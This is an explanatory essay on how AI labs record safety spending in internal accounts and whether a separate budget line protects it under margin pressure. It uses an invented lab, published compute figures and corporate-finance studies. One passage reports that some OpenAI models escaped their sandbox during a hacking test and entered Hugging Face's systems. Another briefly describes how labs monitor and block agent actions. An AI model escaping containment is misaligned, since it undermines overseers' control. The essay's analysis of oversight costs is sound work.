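# Does making safety work visible in internal accounting change how AI labs invest in it?

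## What internal accounting is and how it could affect safety spending

Internal accounting, or management accounting, is the recording and reporting of a company's revenues and costs for its own managers, who use the figures to plan, set budgets and judge how each part of the business is doing. In an AI lab (a company that develops large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), those costs include safety work. This covers alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend; evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour; red-teaming, in which staff attack a model to find its failures; and building and running safeguards against misuse or loss of oversight. All of this draws on the same money and chips that labs use to build and serve their products. OpenAI wrote in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that "Growth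 funds continued investment in research, infrastructure, and safety."

A company can record safety spending within a large research total, as a separate item, or as a charge to the products that benefit. This choice could affect how much safety work a lab funds and whether the funding survives when profits are under pressure, but nobody has yet measured such an effect inside an AI lab. The evidence comes mostly from other industries, along with the limited information that labs have published about their own spending.

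### Accounts for outsiders and accounts for managers

Financial accounting produces the statements that outsiders read. BPP's *Financial accounting vs management accounting* lists the main ones as the income statement (revenue and costs over a period), the balance sheet (what the company owns and owes) and the cash flow statement. Companies prepare them at set intervals under formal standards, and auditors check them. CPABC's *Financial Vs Management Accounting* lists the readers as shareholders, directors, regulators, creditors and auditors.

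No such rules govern management accounts. The law does not require a company to keep them, as O'Reilly's *Management Accounting* notes, and they can cover a day or a year and include forecasts as well as past results. According to AccountingTools' *The difference between financial and managerial accounting*, a management accountant can use any format and will usually choose one that presents the most actionable information to management "in a forceful manner". So a lab could start reporting safety work separately next month, and stop the month after, without asking a regulator or an auditor.

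Published accounts can omit figures that a company's managers have. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company must submit before it sells shares to the public. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the filing does not disclose how much Anthropic pays each of them or earns through each. Anthropic's managers presumably have both figures. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile that draws on the amended filing, puts compute and infrastructure expense at $9.863bn for the third quarter of 2026 and cautions that this includes more than serving customers. An outsider cannot tell from that total how much Anthropic spent on research, let alone on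 safety.

### An invented lab and the basic terms

Labs keep their management accounts private, so an invented lab has to stand in for them. The example lab sells a coding agent, a chat app and an API (direct access to its models for other companies' software). Its accounts for one year look like this:

| Line | Amount ($m) | Safety work inside it ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10,000 | |
| – coding agent | 5,000 | |
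| – chat app | 3,000 | |
| – API | 2,000 | |
| Cost of revenue (serving customers) | 5,000 | 80: safeguard classifiers |
| Research and development | 4,000 | 220: alignment research 120, evaluations 60, red-teaming 40 |
| Other costs | 700 | |
| Operating profit | 300 | |

Safety work therefore costs $300m in total. Safeguard classifiers are models that screen inputs or outputs for misuse while the lab serves customers, so their $80m falls under cost of revenue.

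The broad proportions are realistic for a lab with many customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7bn in 2025: $4.1bn on compute for research and development, $2.7bn on compute for serving customers, and the rest on staff and other costs. Epoch calls these figures somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports. The example lab also spends $9.7bn, but more of it goes on serving customers and, unlike Anthropic that year, the lab makes a small profit. Smaller labs divide their spending differently. The Chinese developer Z.ai spent 59% of its expenses in the first half of 2025 on research compute and only 3% on compute for serving customers, according to Epoch's figures from the company's stock-market listing documents. The example lab's $300m for safety is an assumption.

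A budget sets what each unit of the company may spend in the coming period. Accountants then compare actual spending with the plan and report the difference, or variance. IEEE's *Management accounting* describes unfavourable variances as signals of potential problems in cost control, pricing or efficiency. Senior managers judge a cost centre on what it spends and a profit centre on its revenue minus its cost. In the example lab, each of the three product teams is a profit centre. The central safety group, meaning the teams that do safety work for the whole lab and do not belong to one product, is a cost centre. The difference matters most when a group asks for money, because the coding-agent team can defend another $50m by forecasting $100m of sales, while the safety group usually has no sales to forecast.

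Operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, here 3%. The ratio depends on what the accountants include. For the third quarter of 2026, Sacra reports that Anthropic had an operating margin of minus 3% and an "adjusted" margin of 15%, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. The adjusted margin had been 19% a quarter earlier. Anthropic attributed the fall mainly to $5bn of expensive short-term compute, which was unrelated to safety work but reduced the funds available for everything.

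When margins fall, managers look for discretionary costs, meaning spending they can cut this quarter without reducing this quarter's revenue. Most of the example lab's $220m for alignment research, evaluations and red-teaming fits that description, although a lab that must finish its evaluations before it can release a model would lose sales by cutting them. The lab's total safety spending happens to equal its operating profit, so cancelling all of it would double the profit and lift the margin to 6%. A cut of $50m would raise profit by a sixth. Any resulting harm would probably come later, and some of it would fall on people outside the company.

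Classifiers look more like an unavoidable cost, because they run on customer requests and their cost grows with traffic. But looser screening would also save money immediately, and it might increase revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Not all of those violations concern safety, but enforcement still loses sales, and no safety budget includes that loss.

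### Compute as a second currency

Safety researchers need compute (processing capacity, measured in chip-hours) as well as salaries, and a manager with money to spend cannot always buy more of it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700bn on capacity that year, and that the industry still was not buying enough to meet demand. Labs therefore ration compute internally, much as they do money, often through a separate process.

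Google is the best-documented case. Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026), reprinted in full by Advisor Perspectives (2026), describes an internal market at the company's former Google Brain lab. Each researcher received credits to buy chip time, at a price that rose and fell with demand. Some pooled their credits and spent those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023. It still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but supply tightens whenever the company trains a large model. Former Google researcher Andrew Dai told Bloomberg that one training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work. He also said that researchers who want more compute now favour short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version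 of Gemini, Google's main model. The story does not cover how Google allocates compute to safety teams, but it shows that research with no product behind it can be paused or abandoned.

Paying customers compete with researchers for the same chips. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reports that Google Cloud grew 82% in a quarter while renting out chips that some of Google's own researchers could not get. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research.

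A dollar figure in the accounts can therefore stay the same while the work stops. Alignment research at the example lab could keep its $120m budget and all its staff but still lose most of a quarter's work because the lab moved its chips to a training run. Dollar figures can also understate what compute is worth to the rest of the company. The example lab has revenue of $10bn and a cost of revenue of $5bn, so it makes about $2 of sales for each dollar it spends on serving customers. If customers are waiting for capacity, using $10m of chip time for evaluations loses the product teams roughly $20m of sales, but an accountant who values the chips at cost will record only the $10m.

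### What "visible" can mean

The simplest way to make safety work visible is to give it a separate line in the budget or the monthly cost report. In the example lab, the $220m of safety work would be listed separately from the rest of the $4bn research and development budget, and the accountants might move the $80m for classifiers next to it. Other teams' figures would stay the same.

Charging a shared cost to products, which accountants call cost allocation, lowers the products' reported profits. The company divides the cost among its units by a rule, regardless of how much each unit used. If the example lab divided its $300m in proportion to revenue, the coding-agent team would carry $150m, and its reported profit would fall by that amount. Scholars have argued over such rules for decades with little effect on what companies do, according to the review *Allocations of joint and common costs*.

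If the lab instead charges per use, the product team can lower its bill by using less. The lab sets a transfer price, which is what one team pays another for a set amount of a service, such as one evaluation run or a million requests screened. Google Brain's credits were a transfer price for chips.

All of these entries record what safety work costs. A lab could also record the harm that this work prevents, such as attacks that safeguards blocked or dangerous behaviour that testers caught before release, with or without a dollar estimate of the loss avoided.

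Safety work can also be visible to people other than the managers who set the budget, if a lab discloses its figures to its staff, board, investors or the public. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out how the company allocates its compute, including the percentage of a stated total that goes to safety work (the safety share). According to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic's reasons were that compute allocation shows where developers are putting their effort and that outsiders can verify compute more readily than most other inputs to research.

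In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each lab log all its computing work in chip-hours, publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify it. In their example disclosure, safeguard classifiers have their own category, at 4% of compute. Another 4% goes to research that does little to make models more capable, and 64% goes to research that does more to advance capabilities. Dean and Larsen expect that having to publish would also change conduct inside the company, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they were not lying. That is plausible, but it is a prediction by the scheme's proponents.

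A lab can adopt any one of these practices without the others. For example, it could publish the share of its spending that goes to safety while its product teams never think about that figure, or it could charge every product for safety but show the board only a total.

### The claim in five premises

The hope is that making safety work visible will lead a lab to do more of it. This will happen only if five conditions are all met.

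1. The lab can separate the cost of safety work from its other costs. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives a reason for doubt, since it describes safety research as having "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", which makes it at least partly a joint cost: one that serves two purposes at once and has no single correct division between them.

2. Someone with power over the budget sees the figure. One former Google DeepMind researcher told Bloomberg that running a start-up meant no longer having to ask "like 10 layers above me" for permission to use compute, and a cost report that circulates among team leads may never climb that far.

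3. The figure moves that person to spend more and not less. Management accountants report unusual expenses so that managers will act to improve financial performance, as AccountingTools' *Management accounting definition* explains, and the quickest such action is to cut the expense.

4. The effect lasts when margins tighten. An executive who welcomes a $300m safety line in a good year will meet it again in a bad one, when it may be larger than the profit.

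5. More recorded spending means more safety work done. A lab can raise the figure by relabelling work it was doing anyway, and even Dean and Larsen, who tried to draw the line between capabilities research and the rest, admit that a crisp definition is hard to give.

Being wrong about some of these premises would do more harm than being wrong about others. If no one with power over the budget sees the figure, the lab has wasted some of its accountants' time and safety spending stays the same. But if the figure prompts cuts, the safety group would have been better off with its spending left hidden in the $4bn.

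## What counts as safety work and where its cost is recorded

An income statement groups costs by function: research and development (R&D), cost of revenue, and overhead (general costs such as management, legal work and office security). Safety is not one of these functions, so a lab that wants to know what it spends on safety has to collect the costs from all three and decide whether each item counts as safety work.

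### The usual lines

Labs normally record alignment research, evaluations and red-teaming as R&D, as the example lab does, although they may record testing elsewhere once a model is on sale. They usually split spending on safeguard classifiers, recording the engineers who design and train them under R&D and the cost of running them under cost of revenue. Overhead includes the lawyers and policy staff who write safety reports for regulators, along with some of the security budget.

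For the example lab, the main items look like this:

| Work | Usual line | Amount ($m) | In the $300m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | R&D | 120 | Yes |
| Evaluations | R&D | 60 | Yes |
| Red-teaming | R&D | 40 | Yes |
| Running safeguard classifiers | Cost of revenue | 80 | Yes |
| Designing and training classifiers | R&D | 30 | No |
| Security | R&D and overhead | 150 | No |
| Training from human feedback | R&D | 400 | No |

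The last three amounts are assumptions, like the others. They are already included in the lab's $4bn of R&D and $700m of other costs, so calling them safety work would not change its profit.

The choice of accounting line can still matter to managers. If the lab moved the $80m for running classifiers from cost of revenue to R&D, operating profit would stay at $300m, but gross margin (revenue minus cost of revenue, as a share of revenue) would rise from 50% to 50.8%. Investors read gross margin as a sign of whether each sale makes money. A lab about to sell shares therefore has a small reason to prefer R&D, where the $80m would look more like spending it could postpone.

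### Costs that serve two purposes

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. This makes the model less likely to help with a crime and also better at answering ordinary questions. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that developers first presented the method as an alignment strategy, and gives its author's "loose impression" that it also made models significantly more capable. The post's firmer example is debate, a technique that an OpenAI team proposed in 2018 to keep AI systems aligned with human goals. In the team's own experiments, debate also made image classification more accurate. The post also asks whether alignment is as neglected as people assume, since companies want aligned systems for their greater usefulness.

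Accountants have two standard ways to put bounds on a joint cost. Suppose the example lab would spend $360m on human feedback for its products alone, $250m for safety alone, and $400m for both together. The incremental cost of safety is the $40m it adds to product spending, and its stand-alone cost is $250m. In general, if the joint programme costs *J* and the two purposes would cost *P* (product) and *S* (safety) separately, the safety part lies between *J* − *P* and *S*. The lab can defend any figure from $40m to $250m, and no calculation can determine which is right. The incremental figure is the most useful for a budget, because it is what the lab would save if it dropped the safety purpose. But it depends on an estimate of the $360m, because the lab never ran a product-only programme.

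Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Researchers use it to look for hidden objectives or deception, and engineers can use the same tools to find out why a model keeps failing at a coding task. Often nobody knows at budget time which use will matter more. If a lab approves a project as safety research in January and it leads to a better training method in October, the accountants can keep the cost under safety or move it to another category. Classifying by original purpose gives a stable figure, but people can get more work counted as safety by writing a safety rationale into their proposals. Classifying by effect is harder to manipulate, but the figure arrives too late for the budget, and a safety team's recorded spending would fall when its work turned out to have other uses.

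A single evaluation run can serve both safety and product development. The central safety group can use a test of whether a model finds flaws in software to judge how dangerous the model is, and the coding-agent team can use the same test to judge how good the next product will be. Accountants could ask whether the lab would still run the test if no release decision depended on it. For some tests it plainly would, and the safety purpose then adds only the cost of extra care, such as more attempts per task, outside testers and a written report.

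Cybersecurity is even harder to classify. A lab guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) both because they are valuable property and because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, some OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, during a test of their hacking ability and got into the systems of the code-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI later stopped some training for two weeks while it hardened and red-teamed its research systems. An accountant would normally book the hardening as security, like a new firewall, but it was also safety work because its purpose was to keep the company's own models under control.

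### How far the $300m can move

Assume that $50m of the example lab's alignment research is interpretability work that also improves its models, and that $35m of its evaluations also guide product development. The same year's spending then supports all of these totals:

| What the lab counts as safety work | Total ($m) | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|
| Only research and testing with no product benefit | 135 | 1.4% |
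| All alignment research, evaluations and red-teaming | 220 | 2.3% |
| The same, plus running classifiers (the original count) | 300 | 3.1% |
| The same, plus building classifiers and all security | 480 | 4.9% |
| The same, plus human feedback at its incremental cost | 520 | 5.4% |
| The same, plus all other spending on human feedback | 880 | 9.1% |

The largest total is more than six times the smallest, although the lab did the same work in each case. Few people would defend the $880m, which counts all spending on making the chat app pleasant to use as safety spending. The totals from $135m to $520m are all reasonable for some purpose. A manager who wants to know what the lab could save by abandoning safety work needs something like the $520m, minus the cost of whatever the lab would keep for product reasons. The $135m is more relevant to a researcher who worries that commercial work is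 crowding out everything else.

Joint costs also complicate the theory of how much a lab should spend on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Under the fixed-share rules Gan tested, the lab loses little by committing to a share before anyone knows how well the safety technology will work, unless safety work also advances capability. Human feedback and some interpretability work, which may be large categories, fall under this exception.

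### A definition built to slow capabilities

Westover and Sheffield (2026) approach the boundary between safety and capabilities work by defining capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, they want to limit the compute that AI companies spend on making models more capable, either by law or by voluntary commitment. This requires a standard definition of which uses of compute count, and they set three requirements for it. Restricting the listed activities must substantially slow AI progress. The restriction must still do so when companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape the definition. Reasonable experts must largely agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

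Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three requirements. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies put their remaining compute into safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their exemptions therefore include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If it proves too hard to judge what qualifies, they suggest dropping one or both of these exemptions. Without the safety exemption, even narrow safety work would count toward the capabilities total.

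They use two working rules for doubtful cases. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up progress. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, however the definition classifies them.

Both rules make sense for a limit on capabilities, but they would distort a safety budget. If the example lab's $50m of interpretability work does not speed up progress, labelling it as capabilities does little damage to a slowdown, but it removes $50m from the safety total in the lab's own accounts. If the lab also had to obey a cap on capabilities compute, the interpretability team would have to compete with model training for the capped supply. The second rule has a similar bias. A team of forty people who probe models by hand may cost millions in salaries and use almost no chips, so it would barely appear in a compute log but would be an obvious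 target for cuts in a bad quarter.

Accountants could borrow one feature of the definition. Westover and Sheffield ask experts to agree on how to classify an activity, but not on its eventual effect, and say the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect measure of what will improve capabilities. A lab's accountants face the same limit, because they can check what a team did and which chips it used but not what its findings will be worth in two years. Dean and Larsen likewise count work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities work in their proposed compute reports. A figure compiled under either scheme is best read as a minimum for safety work.

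### What Anthropic's filing separates

Anthropic's filing for its share offering in October 2026 breaks down its $8.9bn compute bill for the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the bill went to R&D, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. The breakdown has no separate line for safety work. If Anthropic follows the usual practice, it counts alignment research and evaluations under R&D, and safeguard classifiers under the cost of serving customers.

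Nobody could work out Anthropic's safety spending from these compute figures. The division between research and customers is already partly an estimate, presumably because the same chips can do either job, and separating safety research from other research would require further judgements within research, the larger part. A safety figure could still appear elsewhere in the filing, since the compute bill is not a full list of costs, and Anthropic can still amend the preliminary prospectus. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stated public purpose alongside its stockholders' interests, but that duty does not create a category of cost.

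### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic had published a more direct figure a month earlier, in September. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. It released the estimate with two other measurements, one of how much AI research is done by AI and one of how well the company oversees its AI agents.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it excludes work that advances both capability and safety, as well as the separate compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers. In the example lab, the same exclusions would leave $135m of the $300m.

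The 6% is a share of the compute used for AI research and development, a total that excludes salaries and the compute that serves customers. If R&D took roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, as the filing suggests for the first half of the year, 6% of research compute would be about 4% of all compute. Adding the classifiers would raise that share by an unknown amount.

The 6% share comes to roughly $270m to $360m for the half-year. The lower figure takes "most" of $8.9bn to be $4.5bn, the least it could be, and the higher one assumes that everything that did not serve customers was R&D. Both also assume that the July share held from January to June, that safety researchers use chips of average cost, and that the filing and the September measurement define R&D in the same way. None of these assumptions is certain, so the figures indicate little more than an order of magnitude.

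Safety's share of compute can also understate a lab's commitment. Anthropic itself gives this caution, according to IT之家, because safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model. Suppose the example lab's $4bn of R&D is $2.7bn for compute and $1.3bn for staff and other costs, and its $220m of safety research and testing is $90m for compute and $130m for staff. The lab could then truthfully report that safety takes 3.3% of its research spending on compute, 5.5% of all its research spending, or 10% of its research spending on staff and other costs, and people would probably quote whichever figure suited their case.

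One week's figure is weak evidence even of the safety teams' usual share of compute, because large training runs dominate the total and they start and stop. If safety teams use 6 units of compute out of 100 in an ordinary week, a new training run that adds 50 units cuts their share to 4%, and a pause that removes 40 raises it to 10%, although the safety teams have changed nothing. OpenAI's two-week halt in August would probably have inflated any safety share measured during it. Nothing indicates that Anthropic picked a favourable week, but readers cannot tell from one week whether it was typical.

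Growth causes a slower version of the same problem. The company's third-quarter bill of nearly $10bn for compute and infrastructure compares with $433m for all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If research compute grows at the same fourfold annual rate, the share of a safety group with a constant chip supply will fall from 6% to 3% in six months. To keep its share steady, the group would have to double its compute every six months and find good uses for it. An outsider needs a series of measurements to tell whether a 6% share is rising or falling.

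The September figures also included a figure of 12%, but press reports disagree about what it measures. IT之家 reports that safety work used about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all AI R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, in which case it would not measure safety work. Until its meaning is settled, the figure is not a sound basis for comparing labs.

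Anthropic treats the exercise as a prototype. Wheatley reports that it described its methods in detail so that other labs could take the same measurements, but comparing labs would still require common definitions and independent checks. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor these metrics, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. It also expects the numbers to change if labs coordinate to slow down.

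Anthropic's measurement suggests that a lab can separate its safety costs. The company sorted its research compute into safety and other work for at least one week, with a stated rule for joint work. For its measure of AI-led research, it drew about 15,000 tasks from records of its staff's work in July and grouped them under 542 headings, according to IT之家. A company with records this detailed could produce a monthly figure for safety costs if its managers wanted one. The figure would depend on the rule for joint work, but most shared costs that companies already report to their managers depend on similar rules.

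### OpenAI's 20%

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% compute overhead. Overhead here means the extra processing a task needs, not the accounting category that includes lawyers and offices. Constantin makes clear that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, so the figure is not a share of OpenAI's total compute.

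Monitoring's share of total compute depends on how much of the lab's work it covers. If the system monitors a fraction *c* of the lab's compute, monitoring takes 0.2*c* / (1 + 0.2*c*) of the new total. Covering 5% of the work would take about 1% of all compute, and covering half would take 9%. If OpenAI monitored all its work, the share would be 16.7% rather than 20%, because monitoring adds to the total. In the example lab, monitoring a tenth of the $2.7bn research compute bill would cost $54m a year. Monitoring all of it would cost $540m, well above the lab's entire recorded spending on safety.

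Monitoring training runs and internal agents is an R&D cost, while monitoring customers' sessions is a cost of revenue. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the new system, so it must either accept a lower margin or divert chips from other work. Either outcome could appear in its accounts with no mention of safety.

OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI is three times as committed. OpenAI's figure is the extra cost of one new system, relative to the work that the system covers. It excludes alignment research, evaluations and any monitoring that OpenAI already had. Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute, and it excludes classifiers. Anthropic also monitors its own agents. In August it analysed more than a billion agent decisions, of which its real-time system had blocked about one in 47,000. Each week another system flags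 around 100,000 transcripts for closer inspection and sends about 50 of them to human reviewers. This monitoring also uses compute, which a lab could reasonably record under safety, security or the general running of its research systems.

The 20% also measures only cost, not how many dangerous actions the monitor catches or what those actions would have led to. A cheaper monitor that caught just as much would be an improvement, but it would lower the figure.

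The pause that came with the announcement may have cost OpenAI more than the monitor did, but ordinary accounts would not record most of that cost. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, on the latest models it was preparing to release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. It still paid salaries and chip leases, which were recorded under their usual headings, and any sales it loses by releasing a model later are not an expense. If a similar delay cost the example lab 1% of its annual revenue, the lab would lose $100m in sales, equal to a third of its recorded safety spending, but that recorded spending would not change.

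### Counting papers

Outsiders without spending figures sometimes count publications instead. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the item was about safety. Finke used these estimates to classify each item as safety or not, then fitted a curve over time for each company. The share of safety items rose for OpenAI and slightly for DeepMind, while Anthropic's showed a "very robust downwards trend", contrary to its reputation.

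Finke acknowledged that the method gives equal weight to a blog post on a company's front page and an entry in an index of papers, and that Anthropic's decline might mean only that its product teams had started to publish more. Finke suggested that a better version would use preprints and weight them by the number of authors.

Readers of Finke's cross-post found larger problems. Many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog that the count missed. DeepMind publishes much scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share. Labs also rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, while many are still willing to publish safety work. Commercial secrecy therefore raises the published safety share above the true one, by an amount that probably varies by lab and year.

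Author counts would not fix this, because the number of papers a lab publishes is only loosely related to how much it spends. Three researchers with a modest supply of chips can write several alignment papers in a year, while a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars may produce no paper at all. If the lab doubled the size of that run, its publication count would stay the same while safety's share of spending fell.

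## A separate budget line when margins are under pressure

Suppose the example lab adopts the definition that puts safety spending at $300m and gives safety work its own line in the monthly cost report. Its plan for the coming year repeats last year's figures, with an operating profit of $300m, but the board wants $400m. Cutting safety spending by a third, or $100m, would close the gap.

The alternatives look worse to a finance chief. Serving customers costs $5bn and brings in about $2 of sales per dollar spent, so cutting $100m of it would lose about $200m of sales and lower profit by another $100m. Taking the money from the $700m of other costs would remove a seventh of the lab's management, legal work and offices. The lab could cut model training more easily, but next year's products depend on it. Most safety work brings in no revenue this quarter, and the new line shows the finance chief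 how much the lab spends on it.

The cut would fall unevenly across the $300m. The lab can't save much of the $80m for classifiers without screening less, and it needs the $60m of evaluations before it can release a model. If it spares both, the whole $100m has to come from alignment research and red-teaming, which would lose 63% of their combined $160m budget.

But a separate line also makes the cut harder to hide. When a figure falls from $300m to $200m in a report that the chief executive reads, somebody has to propose the cut, give a reason and accept blame if a model later causes harm. A separate line also usually has an owner, such as the head of the central safety group, who can bring last year's figure to the budget meeting with a list of the work that would stop. A safety researcher whose salary sits inside a model-training budget can only complain to the manager of that budget.

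### The same cut without a separate line

Now suppose the lab has no safety line. Four research divisions spend $1bn each, including $55m each on safety work. The finance chief asks every division to save $25m, or 2.5%, and lets the division heads choose the projects. The results depend on what they choose:

| How the lab saves $100m | Left for safety research and testing ($m) | What the cost report shows |
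|---|---|---|
| Separate line; executives take it all from safety | 120 | Safety work falls from 300 to 200 |
| Separate line; executives trim all research evenly | 214.5 | Safety work falls from 300 to 294.5 |
| No line; division heads trim all research evenly | 214.5 | R&D falls from 4,000 to 3,900 |
| No line; division heads take it all from safety | 120 | R&D falls from 4,000 to 3,900 |

Without a separate budget line, the finance chief is less likely to cut safety work, but division heads are more likely to. They could cancel 45% of the lab's safety research and testing, and their superiors would see only a 2.5% saving in R&D.

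A rough calculation shows when a separate line helps protect safety work. Let *p* be the chance that executives take the whole $100m from a visible safety line, and assume they otherwise take nothing from it. Let *s* be the share of the $100m that division heads would take from safety work if there were no line. The expected loss to safety work is $100m × *p* with the line and $100m × *s* without it, so the line helps only if *p* is smaller than *s*. If division heads would cut evenly, *s* is 5.5%, and the line does harm even if executives take the money from it only one time in ten. If division heads would take half the saving from safety work, the line helps as long as executives take the money from it less than half the time.

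Nobody has measured *p* or *s* in an AI lab. Researchers have studied how executives at other companies behave when they are about to miss a target, and what happens to spending that is slow to pay off.

### What companies cut to reach a profit target

Many finance chiefs say they would cut such spending. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, found that 78% of the executives they surveyed would sacrifice long-term value for smoother earnings. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), their expanded account of the same survey, reports that 80% of 401 senior financial executives would reduce discretionary spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. It also reports that 55.3% would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value.

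The survey also described a project that would return 16% at a company with a 12% cost of capital. Respondents put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still exactly meet analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if the project would make it miss by ten cents a share. In an interview, one executive said that a prominent company had taken on only two of four very valuable long-term projects. It had enough capital for all four, but its finance chief was worried about the next few quarters' targets.

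Only about one in ten of the executives contacted replied, and they described what they believe they would do. The interviews do suggest why cutting spending is attractive. One finance chief pointed out that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting policies but cannot readily challenge ordinary business decisions. A lab's auditor might question how it values its chips, but would have no grounds to object to a smaller alignment team.

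In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury (2006) used 21,758 yearly company records from 1987 to 2001 to estimate how much companies in each industry normally spent on research, advertising and overhead for a given level of sales. He then picked out companies whose profit was positive but less than 0.5% of their assets. These companies spent less than expected, and the shortfall was 5.91% of assets compared with the rest of the sample, whose median spending was 37% of assets.

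The gap shrank to 1.78% of assets when Roychowdhury compared them only with companies whose profits or losses were also small, which is a fairer comparison because those companies were in a similar condition. For research spending alone, the gap with the full sample was 0.82% of assets, and the statistical evidence was weaker. Companies in the same industry can also follow different strategies, so some of the low spenders may never have cut anything. The findings still fit the survey and suggest that the example lab, with a margin of 3%, is the kind of company where such cuts are tempting.

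### Workplace safety when money is short

Workplace safety is a closer comparison than advertising, because a company that cuts safety spending saves money now and may never have an accident. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied companies under pressure to meet analysts' forecasts. Companies that just met or barely beat the forecast had injury rates about 12% higher than other companies (*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

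UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study by Caskey and Ozel of 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, based on more than 35,000 yearly workplace records. Companies that met analysts' earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share had a median of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the others. Caskey and Ozel found signs that this was because each employee was producing more and companies were spending less. They used general discretionary spending as a stand-in for safety spending, because published accounts don't list safety spending separately.

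The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise insurance costs more, and among companies that depend on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. Caskey and Ozel think managers in these settings find it harder to overlook what injuries cost. That is close to an argument for visibility, but higher premiums and lost contracts also make an injury more expensive for the company, which a budget line for prevention does not. The evidence therefore supports making companies pay for harm at least as strongly as it supports showing managers a figure.

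Much of the harm from a failed AI safeguard would fall on outsiders, as the harm from pollution does. The UCLA review describes a 2022 study in which US companies released 15% more toxins when they were close to missing forecasts than when their results were too far from the forecast to manage.

Caskey and Ozel studied pressure from forecasts, while Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied the effect of being short of money. They matched injury records to the finances of 2,251 US companies from 2002 to 2009 and compared the same workplaces over time. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate was 5.6% higher the following year. Earlier studies had estimated a smaller change in injury rates after an inspection that ends in a fine.

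Indebted companies may differ from others in ways that also affect safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed companies' cash for other reasons: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the credit crisis of 2007–08, and swings in oil prices, which altered the cash available to oil producers' non-oil workplaces. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow lowers injury rates by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test rests on only 19 exposed companies, and Cohn and Wardlaw accept that other explanations remain possible. They also cite an earlier study by Filer and Golbe, in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. That study's sample was small, and a company can cut safety spending in ways that raise injuries without breaking a rule.

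These studies show that pressure tends to reduce discretionary spending and that injuries rise under pressure. They cannot show whether a separate budget line would have helped, because none of them varied whether managers could see safety spending as a separate figure.

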